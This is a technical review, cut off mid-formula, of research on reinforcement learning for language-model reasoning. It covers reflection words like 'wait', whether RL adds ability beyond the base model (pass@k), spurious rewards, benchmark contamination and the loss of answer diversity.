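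The most detailed evidence comes from *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which counts "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints. Eighteen of the models came from reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of them still used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it 4 times in 2.4 million tokens, so most of the reflective answers that Hu and colleagues counted probably contained other reflective words, such as "however". Clipping can't explain why "wait" was so rare in that run, because it never took effect.

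By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on long reasoning began using the word, which their base models had not used. In the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.0 times after the next stage, when the training data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from 5.1 to 12.7.

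Reinforcement learning doesn't always make "wait" more common, even when the base model already uses it. When Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO to the same Olmo base model, the word became slightly less common. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit, but the word disappeared just as completely with a higher limit.

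R1-Zero fits this pattern, since its base model already wrote "wait" occasionally. The one exception among the 18 runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the behavior was latent in the base model, whose pretraining data included a large share of reasoning and synthetic text.

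### Priming a model with the behaviours

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits that a model already has, those habits should affect how much the model gains from training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with the number game Countdown, in which a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by writing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with PPO for 250 steps and four answers per problem. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

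The researchers looked for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (working back from the target, for instance by asking which numbers divide it). They used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers and found more of all four behaviours in Qwen than in Llama before training. Verification and backtracking became more frequent as Qwen improved.

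To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers "primed" Llama before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a small set of solutions to Countdown problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions from prompts that specified which behaviours to include.

| Examples used to prime Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large improvement, with the best versions matching or beating Qwen |
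| All four behaviours, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real reasoning | About 30–35% |

Examples with wrong answers can still help because even a failed attempt at Countdown demonstrates how to try a combination, compare it with the target and move on to another. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that succeed. When the examples contained all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, which suggests that the model keeps the behaviours that are useful for the task.

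The placeholder text rules out extra length as the explanation, but it contains no Countdown moves, so Llama might only have needed practice at the game. The researchers ruled this out in a second experiment. They divided OpenWebMath documents into those with the behaviours and those with almost none, and had a model rewrite both groups in the same question-thought-answer format. They then trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on the first group did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

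This is good evidence that the behaviours a model starts with affect how much it gains. Gandhi and colleagues also call these behaviours necessary for using longer reasoning productively, but one game and two small models are limited evidence for that claim. In Yeo and colleagues' run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4% with no clear increase in how often the model used "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively", and its answers never became longer than the base model's.

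### Copied and assembled reasoning

The quality of the starting examples also matters. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on about 200,000 long solutions from a different source. One set came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. For the other, they prompted an ordinary chat model to produce separate steps, such as clarifying the question, breaking it down and solving a part, and had OpenAI's o1-mini write the reflections. They kept only solutions with correct answers, then trained both models with the same reinforcement learning.

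| Starting data | Stage | MATH-500 (%) | TheoremQA (%) | MMLU-Pro sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled | Fine-tuning | 48.2 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Assembled | After reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Copied | Fine-tuning | 54.1 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| Copied | After reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

Most of the seven-point gap on MATH-500 already existed after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 5.3 points to the copied version and 4.2 to the assembled one. The difference in gains is clearer on TheoremQA, where only the copied version improved.

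Prompted examples worked well for Countdown, where a player mostly needs to try combinations and reject them. In mathematics, it may matter more that a reflection comes where there is something to reconsider, and a solution assembled from separate prompts may not ensure that.

Fine-tuning on short solutions levelled off below 55% on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. Fine-tuning on long solutions passed 70%, and reinforcement learning then added more than three points. The short and long solutions came from different models, so length may not be the only cause.

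### Whether reflection improves the answer

Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This may understate the value of reflection, because a model is more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly. Reflection can improve such an attempt's chances and still leave it more likely to fail than one that went smoothly.

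Kou and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. They gave the Olmo model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| Model | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | 19.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 |

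"Wait" is therefore a sign of errors, and training made it a more reliable one. But correct steps are much more common than wrong ones. If one step in 20 contains an error, only about 13% of the uses of "wait" after training would follow an error. The test also doesn't measure whether the model then fixed the mistake.

Most uses follow correct steps. This fits a finding by Kang and colleagues, cited by Kou and colleagues, that reflections written after a first answer mostly confirm that answer.

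Using a language model to label reflections can be misleading. In a blind test on 60 sentences, experts found that the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% in the Olmo base model to 15.9% after reinforcement learning, but according to one AI judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. The behaviour counts in the Countdown study also came from an AI judge, although the study's accuracy results don't depend on them.

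Blocking words that signal reflection does little harm to performance. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) listed 15 frequent words from QwQ-32B's answers to AIME problems, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and prevented models from writing them. Reasoning became more efficient and performance remained acceptable. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) targeted reflections that only reaffirm earlier content. The first words of these reflections tend to have low probability, so it blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. This shortened answers without hurting performance.

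These results don't mean that checking is useless. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models still checked and revised their work when software blocked reflection markers such as "wait". Asking a model to avoid these words was less effective than blocking them, and could even make "wait" more frequent.

Removing the reasoning lowers accuracy far more. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let four open-weight models finish reasoning, then changed the reasoning text and made them answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as removing the reasoning. Models trained by GRPO showed the same pattern.

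The sentence shuffle is weak evidence that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already finished reasoning and only had to find the sentence with the answer. Cutting the reasoning short is more informative. With the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3%, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38.3% of the problems. With three quarters, the figures were 60.0% and 68.3%. Much of the reasoning on hard problems therefore comes before the answer first appears, so it can't all be confirmation of an answer already found.

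### How R1 returns to the same idea

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 400 of R1's chains of thought on mathematics, confusing sentences, misleading context and harmful requests. R1 usually starts by restating the problem. The next part, typically the longest, breaks the problem down and reaches a provisional answer. R1 then reconsiders that answer, often many times, before writing that it is confident and stopping. Most of the difference in length between tasks comes from how much R1 reconsiders.

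Some of these later rounds introduce a new approach, and others drop one after a sentence or two. Many repeat an earlier check, which the researchers call rumination. In one example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 5! × 3! = 720, which is correct. It then fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. More than ten rounds later it repeats that calculation and again checks which answer is right, and in round 20 it gets another wrong answer, 480.

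This kind of repetition increases with problem difficulty. Marjanović and colleagues note that R1 keeps re-examining points it has just called settled, so its expressions of confidence don't reliably predict whether it will stop. They also warn that DeepSeek's selected and edited fine-tuning examples may have shaped these patterns. Qwen3 reasons in a similar way, but GPT-OSS has a very different pattern, so not all strong reasoning models go back over their answers as R1 does.

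## Whether the training adds ability or brings out what the base model has

Base models already write reflective passages, and reinforcement learning often only makes them more frequent. The same could be true of correct solutions. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200 and the trained model solves it in half its attempts, the trained model is far more useful, but training may not have added any mathematical knowledge. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ability.

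### The argument from many attempts

Their argument has three premises:

1. Pass@k at large *k* shows which problems a model can solve, because a model that can solve a problem will do so at least once in many attempts.
2. Trained models beat their base models at *k* = 1, but the base models overtake them at large *k*.
3. The base model already gives a high probability to the solutions that the trained model writes.

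They conclude that training makes existing solutions likelier, adds no new ones and loses some.

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained, including Zeng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models and DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. They gave each trained model and its base model the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led at small *k*, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images.

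They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 (%) | Similar problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
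| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 821 problems, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) almost tripled, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Most of that loss came after step 150, when pass@1 was hardly rising.

Even in this study, trained models sometimes match or outperform the base model at large *k*. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms in the same set-up, models trained with PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ matched or slightly outperformed the base model at *k* = 256 on the 821 problems. All six algorithms gave higher scores than the base model on MATH-500, by up to 1.2 points. These differences are too small to show new ability, but they do not show a loss either.

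Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 scored well above its base model on pass@*k* at every *k*, so the metric can detect improvement when a model has learned from a stronger one.

### Right answers by luck

The claim that pass@k shows what a model can solve is weakest on AIME, where guessing can produce many correct answers. A program that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 possible answers would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, so it would get about 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 right. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of these problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

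Language models do not guess uniformly, but a base model's answers usually vary more than a trained model's, so it benefits more from lucky guesses as the number of samples, *k*, grows.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's successes were luck. They removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing any reasoning, and the curves looked much the same on the 18 that remained. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution to 5 of these problems and the trained model to 4. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 and 23. The base model's successes were not all luck, but a difference of one problem is weak evidence of which model can solve more.

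*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If 4 of 10 attempts reach the right answer and only 1 of those 4 has correct reasoning, pass@5 is 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

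They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each solution three times. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

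One of the base model's solutions shows why the measure matters. The problem involves a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

However, the judge may be biased toward the trained model. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it can reject a sound solution that leaves out detail, and base models write more such solutions. Wen and colleagues read some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge, but the judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution.

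The advantage also disappeared on other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve most problems through reasoning when given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, possibly because its training problems all had whole-number answers, while many Minerva questions are physics problems with free-form answers.

Lucky guesses have little effect on results for programming problems, because a guess almost never passes every test. The two studies disagree on these problems. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones, while Wen and colleagues found that two models trained from the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1, stayed ahead of it up to *k* = 1,024. The mathematics version of Skywork-OR1 had no such lead, even when the reasoning was checked. Whether training widens the set of solvable problems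 seems to depend on the training run and the subject.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With many rollouts, the average advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

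where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. The proof explains why reasoning improves, but it does not settle the dispute. If *p* is 0, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, and if it is above 0, the base model could already produce some.

### How likely the base model finds the new solutions

To test whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which for an answer of *n* tokens is

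exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ ),

where pₜ is the probability that the base model gives to token *t*. Low perplexity means that the text is unsurprising to the base model. They sampled 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked typical of it.

But because perplexity is an average over tokens, a solution can have low perplexity and still contain a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model assigns probability 1 to 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution and 0.01 to each of the other 10. The solution's perplexity is 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, but the base model would produce all ten unlikely tokens only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If those tokens are the steps that solve the problem, training has added something that no feasible amount of sampling from the base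 model would find.

Comparing which problems each model solved gives better evidence. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved no problem that the base model missed. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model missed, while the base model solved 23.

### Longer training on more kinds of problem

These experiments mostly used a few hundred training steps and one subject. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) suggests that such runs may have ended before the model had explored much. Its longer run produced new patterns of reasoning, although it also reports some loss in pass@k.

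NVIDIA reports that a second version of its ProRL method produced sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. The gains persisted when the training context was cut from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens. The model's answers also shared fewer word sequences with pretraining data, but this is weak evidence of new reasoning because a model can word a method it already had differently.

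Longer training also has limits. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled or even reversed after thousands of steps, so the company tried more rollouts per question instead. Yue and colleagues had found that going from 8 to 32 rollouts raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained one.

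### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a base model could recover if they changed how it generates text but kept its weights fixed. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

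If training only makes a model's most likely answers more likely, sharpened sampling should have a similar effect. This method raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects each change at random, with odds that depend on the probabilities. Karan and Du, who introduced the method, reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

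Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Sharpening raised the model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training. On the 120 AIME problems, sharpening scored about 11%, slightly less than choosing the most likely token at every step. It also doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition. It might do better with a longer token limit.

This result counts against a simple version of the view that training only sharpens the model. It does not refute Yue and colleagues, because a correctness reward, unlike sharpening, favours right answers over more likely wrong ones.

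Token replacement worked much better. The base model and the trained model read the same text, and each picks its likeliest next token. If the two agree, the program samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it writes the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%, which is

(18.44 − 10.00) ÷ (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

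of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77 to 109%. On MATH-500, replacement recovered all of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

| How the answers were generated | AIME pass@1 (%) | AIME pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with the base model's likeliest token wherever the two models differ | 14.74 | 36.67 |
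| Token replacement | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

Every answer with replaced tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only this word recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit of the later replacements came from the trained model's particular choices.

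Few of these choices look like reflection. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings, pauses such as "Wait" and a similar prefix together made up under 3%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model worse. Measures of the base model's uncertainty could locate most of the places where training had changed its predictions the most, but they could not supply the right token.

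The replaced four percent of tokens comes to about 250 per answer, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Answers with these replacements were almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. The experiment traces the gain to a small share of the tokens, but it does not show that the base model could have chosen those tokens by itself.

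With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination produced by replacement 67.5%. A mixture of complete answers from the two models, with 92% from the trained model to match the combination's pass@1, solved 61.5%. The trained model's choices can therefore help solve more problems than its own pass@256 suggests when the base model writes the rest of the answer. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Nobody checked the reasoning in these answers, so some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses, especially since the combination gave more varied final answers than the trained model.

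### Openings that start the reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) got much larger effects from openings alone. They looked for short openings that the base model was already likely to write and sampled 16 answers after each one on 30 training problems. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most, which requires no answer key.

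For Olmo-3-7B, an opening of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version that the Allen Institute had trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about as high as GRPO training on MATH did. The paper's own GRPO training raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

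Longer answers alone do not explain the improvement. The Olmo opening increased the average answer from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers twice that long and scored below the base model with no fixed opening.

The openings appear to work because reasoning regularly followed them in the training data, and a word with no relevant meaning can work too. In the data for a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic chains of thought. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated that training stage. The model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited sample.

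Openings recovered all or nearly all of the gain here but only 35% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, token limits and training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained on harder problems than MATH, so their model probably had to learn more than how to begin a response. Wang and colleagues also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so the method works only if the base model already connects some opening with good reasoning.

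### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carry no information about the right answer and so cannot teach a model mathematics. The table combines their results with the gain for correct rewards from the paper's later conference version.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
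| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with such rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Random advantages cancel on average, but a likely token's probability cannot rise far enough to reach the upper clipping limit, while the lower limit still stops it from falling far. On balance, random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely and strengthen the model's existing tendencies. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such tendency is reasoning in the style of computer code, which correlates with correct answers.

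Gupta and Joshi also describe a competing view that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and that random rewards help strong models because few of their answers are wrong, so the rewards seldom reinforce a mistake. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares training that uses clipping and random rewards with methods that directly make a model more certain. These methods can also improve reasoning without checking the answers.

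### Prompt format and memorised problems

Much of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. The base models had not learned to answer in that layout, so any training that adapts them to it raises the score. Without the template, and with the most likely token chosen at each step, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

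Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the debate, estimates that the Qwen model's starting score may have been understated by about 15 points, at 49.4% instead of a fairer 64.3%. From the higher starting score, random rewards would have added 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the same model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which are easy to add.

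Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data probably also included many of the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced the ending of any problem from LiveMathBench that was published in 2025, after Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none of the AIME 2025 problems.

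Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated calculations that could not have been in its training data. Correct rewards improved it steadily, beyond what they took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its arithmetic. They conclude that the earlier gains came from the model recalling problems from its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contrast between models, with wrong rewards improving Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo-2, and also suggests that memorisation may be the cause. But Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of recalling problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

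*Exploration vs Exploitation* rejects contamination as an explanation for its results because its training problems are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. The model may still have seen the test problems, which is the more serious concern.

### Random rewards on new problems

Memorised test problems cannot explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. Even correct rewards hardly helped the early checkpoints. Later checkpoints improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. With checkpoints from the final stage of pretraining, which used more high-quality and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also brought large gains.

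They then trained two versions of the model, one from just before this final stage and one from shortly after its start, on the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 13.7. The difference must therefore come from what each version had already learned.

Mao and colleagues emphasise their best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The averages are a fairer measure, because picking the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, which brings back the information random rewards were meant to exclude.

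Another experiment replaced each training question with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The models in the successful runs cannot have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have improved their use of knowledge they already had.

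For models like these, a higher benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence of new ability, even when the rewards were correct. Comparing the gain with those from random rewards, a better prompt and a fixed opening for each response shows how much of it needs another explanation. On Wu and colleagues' calculation problems, only correct rewards worked, so some of the gain did need another explanation.

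### Proofs of open conjectures

If a language model proved a conjecture that was still open when its training data ended, the proof would show that a model can do more than retrieve solutions from that data.

A proof produced by a closed system would not show which stage of training supplied the ability. The dispute over pass@k is about the difference between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot measure that difference without access to the closed system's base model. If people had guided the work, the proof would also be weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided.

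It would not contradict the experiments on small models either. Yue and colleagues expected that much larger training runs, or training in which a model acts over many turns and learns from the results, might exceed the limit they had found. Wang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and say that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

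## Loss of variety in the model's answers

A correctness reward gives a correct solution the same score whether it is new or repeated, so it does not stop a model from writing the same solution every time. Someone who asks only once may never notice the loss of variety, but it matters to anyone who samples many answers and picks the best. It also matters during training, because a model that always tries the same approach produces little that is new to reinforce.

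### Tokens, methods and final answers

Variety can mean three different things, and training does not reduce them equally. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible next tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Researchers usually average H over all the tokens in a model's answers. If this average drops towards zero during training, they call it entropy collapse.

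Variety of methods is harder to measure, because two texts can share few words and still solve a problem in the same way. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench from tasks with many right solutions, such as colouring a graph. Its verifier reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. The measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to a question are different solutions,

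1 − Σ q²,

where *q* is the share of correct answers that use a given solution. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.18, and a single solution gives 0.

The variety of final answers is the number of different results a model gives for the same problem. If a problem has only one right answer, every other result is a mistake, so a drop in variety can be an improvement. In 16 answers to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 9.4 different results from the base model and 8.0 from the trained one. The number of different openings fell much more, from 15.6 to 3.2.

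### Why the update narrows the choice

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, then samples A and reaches a right answer. The update changes the scores behind these probabilities in the proportions +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that B becomes less likely even if it would also have led to a right answer. The model now samples A more often, so training reinforces it again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the end of this feedback loop as a confident model that no longer learns.

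Not every update lowers entropy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage.

| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

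The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, probably because a fairly competent model's high-probability tokens are usually good. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also found that tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *UloRL* (2025) traces the fall in entropy to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When training skipped these tokens, entropy rose.

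The same feedback can make one method replace another that is just as good. Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, and both methods always work. The model uses each in 30% of its attempts and fails in the other 40%. By chance, the first group of 8 rollouts contains 3 solutions with coordinates, 2 with triangles and 3 failures. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.77, so the total advantage is 2.3 for coordinates and only 1.5 for triangles. Coordinates are now slightly more likely than triangles, so the next group will on average contain more solutions that use them, which widens the gap. Once the model uses triangles in only 2% of its attempts, only 15% of groups contain a triangle solution to reinforce.

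If chance had favoured triangles in the first group, the model would probably have come to favour them too. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all 8 answers are right, so one method becomes most dominant on questions that keep producing some wrong answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised model and conclude that the concentration comes from the updates, since the reward is the same for all correct solutions.

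In experiments, training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Much of the loss of variety can happen after accuracy has stopped rising. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of this loss and lowered pass@1 only slightly.

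They argue that training on a question with even one right answer in 8 rollouts cannot raise pass@256, because a model that succeeds one time in eight will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. But a single success may be luck, and if the true rate is 0.5%, pass@256 is only 72%. The argument still holds for most questions, and training only on questions with no right answer among the 8 raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Their rewards were +1 and −1, so the wrong answers to these questions could still affect the model, whereas they would have had no effect under GRPO.

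### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families without any measure to keep entropy up. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had already fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The test score *R* closely followed

R = −a eᴴ + b,

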